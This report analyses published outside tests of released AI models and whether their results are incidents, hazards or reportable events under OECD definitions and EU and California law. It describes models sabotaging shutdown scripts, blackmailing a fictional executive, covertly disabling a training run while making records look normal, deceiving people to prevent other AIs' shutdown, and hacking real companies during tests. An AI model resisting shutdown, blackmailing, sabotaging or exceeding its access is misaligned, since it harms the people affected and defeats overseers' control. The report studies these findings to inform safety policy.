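# Misaligned behavior found by outside researchers in released AI models, and whether it counts as an incident

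## Outside tests of released AI models and the meaning of "incident"

Outside testing of an AI model is testing by a person or organization that did not develop it. The models discussed here are the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the testers include non-profits, academic groups, rival companies and government institutes. Much of their work concerns released models, meaning those that customers or the public can already use, including models sold only to approved customers. Since 2025, outside testers have reported released models resisting shutdown, blackmailing fictional managers and deceiving people. There is no agreement on whether such a report is a research result, a hazard, an incident, or notice that starts a developer's legal duty to report.

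Two studies from 2025 started the argument. In May, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models simple math problems and asked them to allow a shutdown if one came. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*. In a later test of thirteen models, the three most capable resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time when they were not told to allow it, though Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that clearer instructions removed most of this resistance.

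In the other study, from June 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested sixteen models, its own and its rivals'. Each model handled email for an invented company and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic had written the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to avoid being replaced, and it knew of no such conduct in real deployments.

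### Who tests, and with what access

A non-profit like Palisade needs nobody's permission to test released models. It tested models that already helped to power ChatGPT and posted the results on X. University groups can do the same. In April 2026, *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, described leading models that tampered with shutdown mechanisms and used deception to pursue goals that conflicted with their users' instructions.

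Testers without special arrangements can use the public product, such as the ChatGPT app, or the programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) point out in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that ChatGPT can include instructions and safety filters that the API lacks, and that much of what they found through the API will therefore not apply to ChatGPT. A business that builds its own agent on the API, however, gets something much closer to what an API tester used.

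Ordinary access also limits what a tester can learn. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that a commercial model's guardrails can hide its capabilities, and that usage limits may leave a tester with too few runs for sound statistics. They use the term black-box access for cases where a tester can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access opens all of them and lets the tester retrain the model.

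Rival companies have tested each other's models with slightly more access than customers get. Bowman and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house tests on the other's public models through the public API. Each company relaxed some of its own filters for the other's tests, but Anthropic still could not use tests that depend on reading the OpenAI models' private reasoning text.

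Government institutes can get much more access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models with the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, switched off. Its researchers also read the models' full reasoning text, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues did with Anthropic and OpenAI models in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The aim is to learn the most a model can do. However, nobody can buy the tested configuration, a point that UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) makes about its own tests.

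Developers also pay outside contractors to attack or assess their models. The contract sets what the contractors can access and what they must keep secret. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements and agreed rules of engagement among the usual legal safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, notes that companies have insider access but also a conflict of interest, while third parties may be free of the conflict but often lack the access. Paid contractors gain some of that access but are less independent than third parties the developer doesn't pay.

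### What the tests measure

Most of the behavior in these reports is elicited, meaning that it appears because a tester built a situation to bring it out. In one test by Bowman and colleagues, for example, an automated auditor let GPT-4.1 find a file of press contacts at a troubled water utility, and the model emailed the reporters. Testers work this way because the behavior they worry about may be rare, and ordinary testing before release could easily miss it.

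The water utility was part of a simulated scenario, a test in which the company, people and messages are all invented. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test that placed GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional startup founder who wanted a payment to himself removed from a spreadsheet. The model removed it. Simulation is meant to prevent real consequences, and usually does, but a UK AISI test with open internet access reached real people in July 2026.

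*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that give models access to dangerous tools, similarly distinguishes what a model "can" do from what it "would" do. For example, the ability to write a threatening email is a capability, and how often a model writes one while managing real inboxes is a propensity.

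Testers often use the word more narrowly, to mean what a model does once it has the opportunity. Bowman and colleagues explicitly set aside how likely such opportunities are in the real world. But the frequency of a behavior in real use is how often the triggering situation arises multiplied by how often the model misbehaves when it does. A blackmail rate of 96% estimates only the second factor, for one wording of one situation. At that rate, an email agent would make about one threat per ten million sessions if it met the situation once in ten million sessions, and about one per thousand if it met it once in a thousand. The scenario provides no evidence about which frequency is closer to the truth.

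Even failure rates within a single scenario are hard to compare across models. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, where a model objects to an experiment at an AI company, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did so in a combined 200 runs. This is decent evidence that the behavior recurs in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but much weaker evidence that the other models are safer, because Lynch and colleagues had searched for failures using only a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that the other models might have failed in a different version of the setup.

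A further complication is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that somebody is testing it. In an early example, Claude 3 Opus remarked during a retrieval task that the text it was looking for might be a joke or a check on its attention. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Models can therefore tell the difference when asked, but Li and colleagues did not try to measure whether they wonder about it unprompted and act on the answer.

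Evaluation awareness can bias a result in either direction. A model that recognizes a test may behave well because it is being examined, or badly because nothing in the scenario is real. The evidence so far is mixed. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved far more often when its reasoning stated that the situation was real, which suggests that such tests may understate the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed covert sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced a suspicion of being tested and in 4 of the 8 where it did not, but these samples are too small to support a conclusion.

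Testers also disagree on what to do when a model voices awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a leading model because the model did this so often. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their analysis for much the same reason. Yet they also advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model describes the scenario as simulated in its reasoning. The July 2026 test supports this advice, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real people.

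### What release changes

Before release, a developer decides which outsiders get access to a model, for how long and on what terms, and it can hold the model back if the test results are bad. The access may be short. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an independent testing organization, and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Once a model is released, anyone with an account can test it and publish the results whenever they choose. Palisade's findings were already public on X when Live Science's article about them appeared, and OpenAI had not yet replied to Live Science about them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (August 4, 2026) carried disclosures from two outside testers.

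The developer keeps some control. It can close an account, as Anthropic did when it revoked OpenAI's access shortly after their joint exercise. Techzine (2025) reports a dispute over terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests. The developer can also keep some systems in-house or offer versions with fewer guardrails only to selected customers, and tests of the public product won't cover those.

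The larger change is that a bad result after release may describe a risk that already exists in every deployment resembling the test, whereas before release the developer can still keep the risk from the public. Fixing the problem after release also means changing a product that people already rely on. How likely it is that the risk already exists depends on the test setup. If the tester worked with the filters off, or with a chain of coincidences that no real office would produce, perhaps no deployment resembles the test.

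Release also produces deployment traffic, the record of what real users and their agents do with a model, and this evidence can count against a finding. Bowman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the models they tested had been in use for some time, which they thought made further major surprises less likely. But the developer holds most of that record, so an outside tester usually cannot find out how often the situation that triggers the behavior arises.

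### Incidents, hazards and reportable events

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes an AI incident, which leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an AI incident, much as people would call a loose stair carpet a hazard and a tenant's fall on it an incident. Others use the term "incident" more loosely. UK AISI, for example, declared a "security incident" in July 2026 although its investigation identified no resulting real-world harm.

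Whether an event must be reported depends on statute, not on whether it is called an incident or a hazard. A building code might require a landlord to report broken bones but not bruises, or to report certain defects before anyone has fallen. For AI, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents," and the European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents." Each law has its own definition, and a test result must be reported only if it fits that definition.

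Duties of this kind often depend on what the responsible party knows, and lawyers distinguish actual knowledge from constructive knowledge. A company has actual knowledge of what its people know, such as a loose carpet that the landlord's caretaker has seen. It has constructive knowledge of what the law treats it as knowing because a reasonably careful company would have found it out. If nobody from the landlord's company climbed the stairs for six months, a court may decide that somebody should have, and treat the company as though it knew about the carpet.

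If an AI developer's safety staff read a tester's paper, the developer has actual knowledge of what the paper claims. It does not yet know that the claim is true, or that the behavior occurs when its customers use the model. If nobody at the company read the paper, the question is whether a careful developer would have read it, and perhaps whether it would also have repeated the test.

### Three views of a test result

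One view is that a test result is not an incident. Lynch and colleagues say this of their own findings, which they call "not real-world incidents" but "early warning signs" for developers and auditors to measure and reduce. The blackmail in their tests had no real victim, and a tester who looks for failures should expect to find some.

Another view, which uses the OECD's definition of a hazard, is that because the model is already in use, a test that exposes a plausible route to harm has revealed an AI hazard, whether or not any harm has followed. The third view borrows from drug and product safety law and is based on what the developer now knows. A manufacturer that learns of a possible danger from someone else's research may have to investigate and report it, and on this view a published test puts an AI developer in a similar position.

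A person could believe at once that no incident has occurred, that a hazard exists, and that the developer is on notice of it. The disagreement is mostly about what the developer then has to do, which depends on questions of fact and law. The first is whether the results hold up when other people repeat the tests with clearer instructions. If they don't, there is little left to classify. Whether the behavior appears in real use matters most for the hazard view, which requires a plausible route from test to harm. The notice view depends more on the wording of the statutes, on whether their exceptions for evaluations cover outside testers, and on when published research makes a developer legally aware. Another question is how much a developer or regulator should rely on the testers' word, since several of them have a mission to warn about AI or sell models of their own.

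## The view that a test result is not an incident

People normally call something an incident when it has happened to somebody. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario the executive was fictional, so nobody received a threat, and holders of this view conclude that the result is not an incident. Lynch and colleagues use the word in the same way. They call their simulated failures "case studies" and reserve "incident" for a real event, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack that could have damaged the reputation of a real person, a maintainer of the software library matplotlib who had rejected the agent's code.

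Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the blackmail study, has defended it in similar terms. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, he wrote that the finding came from stress-testing and "doesn't represent normal usage." Anthropic's discussion of the study made this prominent, he said, but most of the press coverage did not.

Reserving the word "incident" for real events also has practical benefits. At Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate, a tester who ran the scenario a thousand times would add about 960 entries to any register that counted simulated incidents, without making the world more dangerous. Such a register would mostly measure how much testing people do. It would also give developers a reason to discourage outside tests, since each one could add to their record.

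A model can be unsafe to use even if no incident has occurred. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, stresses that the blackmail study tested models that had already been released. The simulation had no victim, but that is no evidence about whether customers who gave the same models access to real inboxes were safe. People who don't count test results as incidents can acknowledge the risk to those customers, as Lynch and colleagues do when they call their results early warning signs, and still think it should be called something other than an incident.

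The argument is weaker when it requires harm as well as an event. Air safety investigators call a near-collision between two airliners an incident even though everyone lands safely, and UK AISI used the word just as broadly in July 2026. The view is easier to defend if it requires that something happened outside the simulation, whether or not anyone was hurt.

### Circumstances written by the tester

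Aengus Lynch, the lead author of the blackmail study, told Transformer how the team built its scenario. If the model planned to email the chief executive, the researchers added a line to its prompt saying that the executive was on a plane and unreachable. He said that "eventually you just close off these options" until the harmful action is the best one left. He wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" because he thought people needed to see what the risks look like.

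A result obtained this way depends on the scenario as much as on the model. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make this argument at length in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They work at UK AISI, which runs such tests itself. They accept that the blackmail study shows models can behave unethically, but they think it reveals "relatively little about their propensity to do so," because nobody knows whether the models would do the same in a less contrived setting. They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed his recordings of the chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. The blackmail team did its prompting deliberately and openly, which is more honest, but the result is hard to interpret for the same reason.

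Summerfield and colleagues also think that much of the alarm comes from the cover story. If a tester tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better, the model may waver between the two. They consider this formally equivalent to many findings about "scheming," such as a model that wavers between an order to finish its task no matter what and an order to shut down. Yet they think nobody would cite the dessert result as evidence of a threat to humanity.

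The shutdown experiments raise a similar problem. Thorstad points out that the shutdown notice arrived in the middle of a task and gave no reasons, and he expects models to be more likely to obey an urgent request backed by good reasons. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the results do not yet distinguish self-preservation from ambiguous instructions or an incentive to finish the task. They don't dismiss the findings, but they want each claim limited to what its evidence supports.

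The tester's choices can affect the result even after the model has finished answering. Gupta and colleagues took one set of answers from models retrained on narrow data and scored it several times, changing only the AI judge and the treatment of borderline scores. The share of answers that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Some critics go further. Transformer quotes David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, calling the methodology flawed and "effectively designed to grab headlines." Summerfield and colleagues, whose paper he was responding to, don't draw that conclusion. They ask for better experiments because they think the risks should be taken seriously.

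This argument is very strong against treating a 96% blackmail rate as a forecast. It is much weaker against the claim that a customer can't rely on the model never to blackmail anyone, because a single run is enough to support that claim, however artificial the setup. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, an online defense of such tests, considers the complaint that the scenarios took hundreds of iterations to develop. That number matters a great deal when estimating how often a failure occurs, but less when showing that it is possible.

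Lynch's team had removed the harmless ways for the model to succeed, but Lynch answers that the model always had a harmless option, which was to accept being replaced. This answer seems right, if incomplete. An employee would not have much of an excuse for blackmailing his manager, even if he had no other way to keep his job.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model in a test to an actor who plays a gangster. An audience that sees the character shoot a rival on stage learns little about how the actor behaves at home. However, a model in real use also works from a prompt that gives it a role, and that role may be the same one it had in the test, this time with access to real emails.

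People other than testers can also create a model's circumstances. Anyone who can email an agent controls part of what it reads, so a hostile colleague could in principle supply the threat and the compromising secret on purpose. It is an open question whether this would work as well as the researchers' version, but it means that a situation like the one in the test could occur outside it without a coincidence.

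The argument that researchers made up the circumstances is about what to expect in deployment, and it adds little to the question of whether an incident has occurred. A simulated office has no victims, however ordinary it is, and a threat made in a real office is real even if it took an unlikely series of coincidences to produce it. Lynch and colleagues ask whether real customers might end up with something like their test setups, and whether models act the same way when nobody is auditing them. Someone could answer yes to both questions and still say that no incident has happened yet.

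### Crash tests and road accidents

In a car crash test, engineers drive a car into a barrier on purpose, with dummies in the seats, and nobody counts the result as a road accident. The blackmail scenario is similar in the ways that matter for classification. The tester sets up the situation, uses stand-ins for people, and wants any failure to happen where it can't hurt anyone.

However, a crash test is usually better evidence about ordinary use. Crash testers put every car through the same few collisions, at speeds and angles that resemble common accidents. Lynch and colleagues instead adjusted their scenarios to the models they were working with. This is more like an engineer changing the angle of a collision until a door comes off, then reporting that angle. The manufacturer should want to know about the door, but the test doesn't measure how often doors come off on real roads. A model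 might also behave more carefully because it recognizes that it is being tested, which a car can't do.

The main reply is that the car may already be on sale. A bad crash test can then lead to a recall before any customer has crashed, because every car of that design has the same weakness. The test is still not an accident, but the manufacturer has to act on the result.

How well this reply applies to AI depends on how common the triggering situation is. Cars hit things at ordinary speeds every day, so a car that fails at those speeds will hurt people. Nobody knows how often an email agent encounters anything like the blackmail scenario. But bosses presumably ask assistants to remove awkward lines from spreadsheets quite often, so GPT-5.5's deletion of the founder's payment looks more like a car failing at an ordinary speed. A developer has more reason to treat the deletion as a product defect,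 even though the blackmail is more shocking.

### Software vulnerabilities and security breaches

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product, and a breach occurs when somebody uses one to get in. For example, a researcher might buy a smart lock and discover that it opens for any phone that sends it a certain message. Every customer's lock has the same vulnerability, but no breach has occurred if no burglar has used it. Under a practice called coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the manufacturer privately and gives it time to fix the lock before publishing the details. Some manufacturers pay a reward, known as a bug bounty. If burglars have already used the flaw, the manufacturer also has to find out which doors they opened and warn the owners.

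The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected hardware and software sold in the EU, makes this distinction. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is "exploitable" if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions." It is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares "actively exploited" vulnerabilities with "known exploited vulnerabilities," a related category in US security practice.

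Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must report a vulnerability only when it is actively exploited. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's briefing, says that the existence of a vulnerability, "however serious," does not trigger the duty by itself. Once a manufacturer becomes aware of active exploitation, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a fuller notification is due within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

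The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products that were already on the market. Most of the Act's other rules apply from 11 December 2027. Before the reporting duty began, companies' disclosure of vulnerabilities was mainly voluntary, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026).

The Act's treatment of testers especially supports this view. Its preamble states that flaws found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. Anyone, including manufacturers, may report such flaws and near misses voluntarily. If lawmakers treated AI models the same way, an outside tester's result would be something to disclose and fix, and reporting would become mandatory only once the behavior had affected a real user.

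The Act supports this view only by analogy, because it often will not apply to the models themselves. Addleshaw Goddard notes that it excludes software that users only access remotely, unless the software supports the functions of a covered product. A chatbot that people use only through a website therefore seems to fall outside it. Laws written for AI are worded differently, and California's SB 53, for example, includes an exception for evaluations.

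The analogy is also imperfect because active exploitation requires a malicious actor, while an email agent could blackmail someone without any attacker being involved. The nearest equivalent is probably the behavior occurring in real use, whatever triggered it. This difference supports the developer's position when the behavior appears only in rare situations. Attackers look for the unusual input that exploits a software flaw and then send it repeatedly, so the flaw can be dangerous even if nobody would ever trigger it by accident, whereas few people would want to trigger a blackmail threat from their own assistant.

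However, a rule that requires evidence of real harm or misuse depends on somebody noticing the harm or misuse. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled a training run and left records that made the run look normal. If a model did this at a real company, the evidence needed to trigger the reporting deadline might never appear.

The reply to the vulnerability analogy is that a flaw in software already in use is a present risk. A burglar could open the smart lock tonight. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027, a manufacturer that knows or has reason to believe that its product fails the Act's essential security requirements must immediately correct it, or withdraw or recall it where appropriate, even if no one has attacked it.

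The Act also sometimes requires a report before any harm has occurred. Manufacturers must report "severe incidents," including those only "capable of" damaging a product's ability to protect important data. If an attacker slipped malicious code into the channel that delivers a lock's security updates, the manufacturer would have to report it even if no customer had yet lost anything. But that case would involve a real intrusion, which a simulated scenario does not.

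The comparison with software vulnerabilities gives an AI developer a good reason not to file an incident report each time an outside tester publishes a result. But it doesn't justify leaving the model unchanged, since software makers can't treat a flaw as harmless just because a researcher found it before an attacker did.

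## The view that a test result reveals a hazard under the OECD definitions

People who agree that a simulated blackmail threat harmed nobody may still use the OECD's term "AI hazard" for what it revealed about a model already on sale. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines a hazard as an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Whether a test result fits that definition depends mostly on what "plausibly" means.

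### The definitions

An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
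- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the event or circumstance only "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms.

A serious AI incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to one of these harms, or to a disaster that a community may be unable to cope with on its own. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious.

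To call a test result a hazard under the OECD definitions, a person has to identify an event or circumstance, an AI system's part in it, a harm the definitions list, and a plausible way the event or circumstance could lead to that harm.

The OECD has kept these definitions. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) repeat them in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which proposes a standard form with 29 questions. Seven are mandatory, including one on severity whose possible answers include "hazard" and "serious hazard". The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) still used the categories of incident and hazard.

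### Applying them to two runs

In some test runs, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script. The tester staged the situation, but each of these runs was a real event in which the model changed a file on a computer. Each involved the use of an AI system and arguably a malfunction, and the OECD definition of a hazard covers both.

The harm is harder to identify because resisting a shutdown isn't on the OECD's list of harms, so someone has to explain what harm it would lead to. For example, an agent might be deleting a company's customer records by mistake and continue after an employee tried to stop it. The company's losses would count, because Perset and Aranda include financial harm under harm to property. But this could happen only if the agent had permission to tamper with the mechanism for stopping it and the employee had no quick alternative, such as cutting off its access to the records.

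Blackmail would take fewer steps to cause harm than shutdown resistance. If Claude Opus 4 sent its threat to a real executive, the threat could cause psychological harm immediately, and reputational harm if the affair came out. The OECD's categories include both. The first step is doubtful, though, because nobody knows how often an email agent meets such a situation. Shutdown resistance starts from a common situation, since people often stop agents while they are running, but the later steps are doubtful because a failed first attempt to stop an agent presumably rarely hurts anyone.

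It would be harder to show that either result is a serious hazard. For instance, an agent that resisted shutdown while running part of a power grid might cause a serious incident, but only if someone had given it that job without a separate way to stop it.

### The run or the disposition

A run is an event, but it would be odd to call the run itself the hazard. Blackmailing a fictional executive harms no one, and the run is over by the time anyone reads about it. Perset and Aranda do classify near misses as hazards, but they mean events that could have led to an incident, and a properly sealed simulation could not have. If an inspector tugs at a stair carpet and it slips, the hazard is the loose carpet that the tug revealed.

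The better candidate for the hazard is the model's tendency to act this way in this kind of situation, combined with the access customers give it. The word "circumstance" is broad enough to cover that combination. Perset and Aranda also write that AI hazards are "not simply AI models in general" but also elements of a system's design, training and operating context. An email agent's access to an inbox is part of its operating context.

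On this reading, the hazard began when customers first gave the model the relevant access, and it would exist even if nobody had run the test. It also means that a tester can find a real hazard and misdescribe it. If o3 resisted shutdown because its instructions were ambiguous, which Gupta and colleagues consider possible, the hazard is a model that handles ambiguous shutdown instructions badly. The definitions still apply because they don't depend on motive, but customers could do much more about this hazard by writing clearer instructions.

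The OECD also runs a public database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which classifies events in the news as incidents or hazards. The AIM entry *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025) classifies Palisade's shutdown tests as a hazard. It first describes the run, in which o3 modified its own shutdown code, and then turns to the model's disposition, stating that the refusal "could plausibly lead to harm if it occurred in real-world applications." This explanation leaves open the most difficult question, which is whether the behavior would occur in real applications, even though the plausibility of harm depends largely on the answer.

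### How likely harm must be, and who decides

Perset and Aranda give no threshold for "plausibly." They say risk depends on both how likely an event is and how severe its consequences would be, as with a chemical plant that might explode in a densely populated area. By that reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance of many deaths might qualify as a hazard while the same chance of an embarrassing email would not. However, the hazard definition doesn't tie plausibility to severity. A note beneath it, which includes AI-related risks "to the extent that such risks could lead to AI incidents," omits the word "plausibly."

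Governments that adopt the definitions can set their own thresholds. In AIM, language models classify the events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, first discards news events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then labels each remaining event from a summary, and the models repeat the process for the individual articles. The event takes the most common label among its articles, so an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labeled hazards. Under this procedure, an OpenAI model would have classified the behavior of another OpenAI model in the shutdown tests.

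The OECD warns readers not to report AIM's content as its official view, so the hazard label on Palisade's result is weak evidence of what the OECD thinks. A language model assigned the label by applying the definition to news reports about the test.

AIM's explanations also tend to apply a low standard. For deception tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, the OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) bases the hazard label on potential harm that is "credible and recognized by the researchers." But researchers usually test for deception because they already think it could be harmful. If their concern is enough, nearly every published safety test will reveal a hazard.

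A more demanding approach would be to name an existing product, check that it gives the model the access it had in the test, and ask whether each remaining step happens in practice. The number of users also matters. Suppose an email agent handled a million sessions a day and made a threat in one of every ten million. It would threaten somebody about every ten days, which most people would probably call plausible harm, even though any single customer could reasonably ignore the risk. These numbers are invented, so they don't show that blackmail is a hazard.

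### Why the label suits a released model

Classifying a test result as a hazard records a warning without implying that anyone was hurt. This keeps fictional victims out of incident registers and treats the result much as the OECD treats a near miss.

Outside testers could also use the OECD's form as it is. Someone from Palisade could identify as working for a "public interest body or NGO," or as knowing about the matter through research, then give the model's name and version and the steps to reproduce the result. The form also requires a type of harm, such as physical or economic. Choosing one would be slightly awkward for a shutdown test, but the requirement is useful because it makes the tester commit to an account of how the behavior could harm someone.

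Perset and Aranda say that hazards may be present at any stage of a system's life, so an unreleased model can be a hazard too. But the label should be taken more seriously after release, because harm can then occur without any further decision by the developer.

Testing before release also cannot find everything. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that capabilities may emerge unexpectedly after deployment and recommends both incident reporting and further evaluations at that stage. Without a hazard category, a bad result from one of those evaluations would have to be recorded as an incident or left unrecorded. AIM has used the category for such a result. In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception to prevent the shutdown of other AI systems, without being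 instructed to. AIM labeled this a hazard in the OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) because the risk was credible and no harm had occurred.

Reports from real use make some routes to harm more plausible. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project with UK government funding, counted more than 300 real-world cases in July 2026 of AI systems escaping their users' control, lying, ignoring instructions or acting harmfully, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). But that total is too broad to settle whether any particular test result is a hazard.

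### Limits, counting and duties

A determined tester can get a model to do almost anything, so critics may worry that everything will become a hazard. AIM's broad use of the category adds to that worry. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) labels a company's warning about its unreleased models as a hazard. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) does the same for OpenAI's decision to dissolve the team that monitored catastrophic risks, because it "plausibly increases the chance of future AI incidents," a standard that could also cover a budget cut.

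The definition can be read more narrowly than this if "plausibly" applies to the whole route from behavior to harm, not only to the behavior. A tester might persuade a model to open the airlock of an invented spaceship, but no customer uses a chatbot to control an airlock, so that result reveals no hazard by itself. A test in which an email agent deletes records at its user's request could reveal one, because businesses use agents with that kind of access. This reply defends the definition better than it defends the category in practice, because the OECD has not told anyone to apply the definition so strictly.

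Treating each run as a separate hazard also makes counting a problem, because a tester could produce a thousand hazards in an afternoon by repeating one test. If the hazard is the model's disposition to misbehave, those runs are all evidence about one hazard, and repeating the test only improves the estimate of how often the model misbehaves in that situation.

However, dispositions are not always easy to separate, and AIM both splits and combines findings. Its first entry on Palisade's shutdown tests also covers a different researcher's work, in which o3 discovered a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Two days later, the OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) covered o3's shutdown resistance again, along with blackmail by Claude Opus 4. Findings are split partly because AIM collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD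 acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A single finding can therefore appear as several if journalists keep covering it.

Software security has a reasonable solution, which is to give a flaw one identifier however many computers run the affected code. The Linux flaw, for example, is CVE-2025-37899. A register of AI hazards could similarly keep one record for each combination of model version and triggering situation, and add later tests to that record. The sixteen models in Anthropic's blackmail study would then have separate records, which seems right because customers need to know about the model they use. The OECD's form already has questions about the model's version and how to reproduce the problem, but both are optional.

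The objection that a hazard label creates no duty is correct. A developer could agree that its model is a hazard and leave it unchanged. Perset and colleagues say that their framework gives no specific guidance on preventive or corrective action, and that it complements national reporting rules without replacing them.

Defenders of the hazard label can answer that it is easier to use because testers can apply it on modest evidence and developers have less reason to contest a label that carries no penalty. Policymakers still get a record of which models misbehave and how. That is a decent argument for keeping a register, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks the developer of a released model must act on a bad result, because that obligation would have to come from a statute or from what the developer now knows.

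### Simulated and real targets

A model's release matters most when the targets in a test are simulated. Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* that Claude Opus 4's blackmail first appeared in the safety report for the newly launched model. The model's behavior was the same before and after the launch, but after it customers could give the model access to their own email.

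When a test reaches real targets, it matters much less whether the model has been released, because the definition of an incident covers harm during development. During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) treats this as harm that had already occurred, because the attack compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure, although no customer data was stolen.

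A test can also reach real people without causing any identified harm, as a UK AISI test did that month. Under the OECD's definitions, this should be a near miss, and therefore a hazard, unless the contact itself harmed somebody. In the OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), AIM nevertheless classified a group of cases, including the UK tests, as an incident "despite no successful harm." It cited pressure on software maintainers and attempts to insert malicious code. Pressure on a maintainer might count as psychological harm, but a failed attempt is not harm under the definition.

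Unlike the OECD, the AI Incident Database counts near harms as incidents, as well as actual harms. Its *Claude Opus 4.7* page lists as an incident a security test in which the model reportedly compromised a real company's systems. That test would probably also count as an incident under the OECD's definitions, because of the damage to the company.

The table applies the OECD's wording to the four combinations, and does not follow AIM's labels where they depart from it.

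| | Released model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated targets** | Hazard, if an existing use of the model offers a plausible route to harm | Possibly a hazard, but a weaker case, because the developer can still fix the model or hold it back |
| **Real targets** | Incident if the test caused a listed harm; hazard if it caused none but could have | Same as for a released model |

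## The view that a test result puts the developer on notice, as in drug and product safety law

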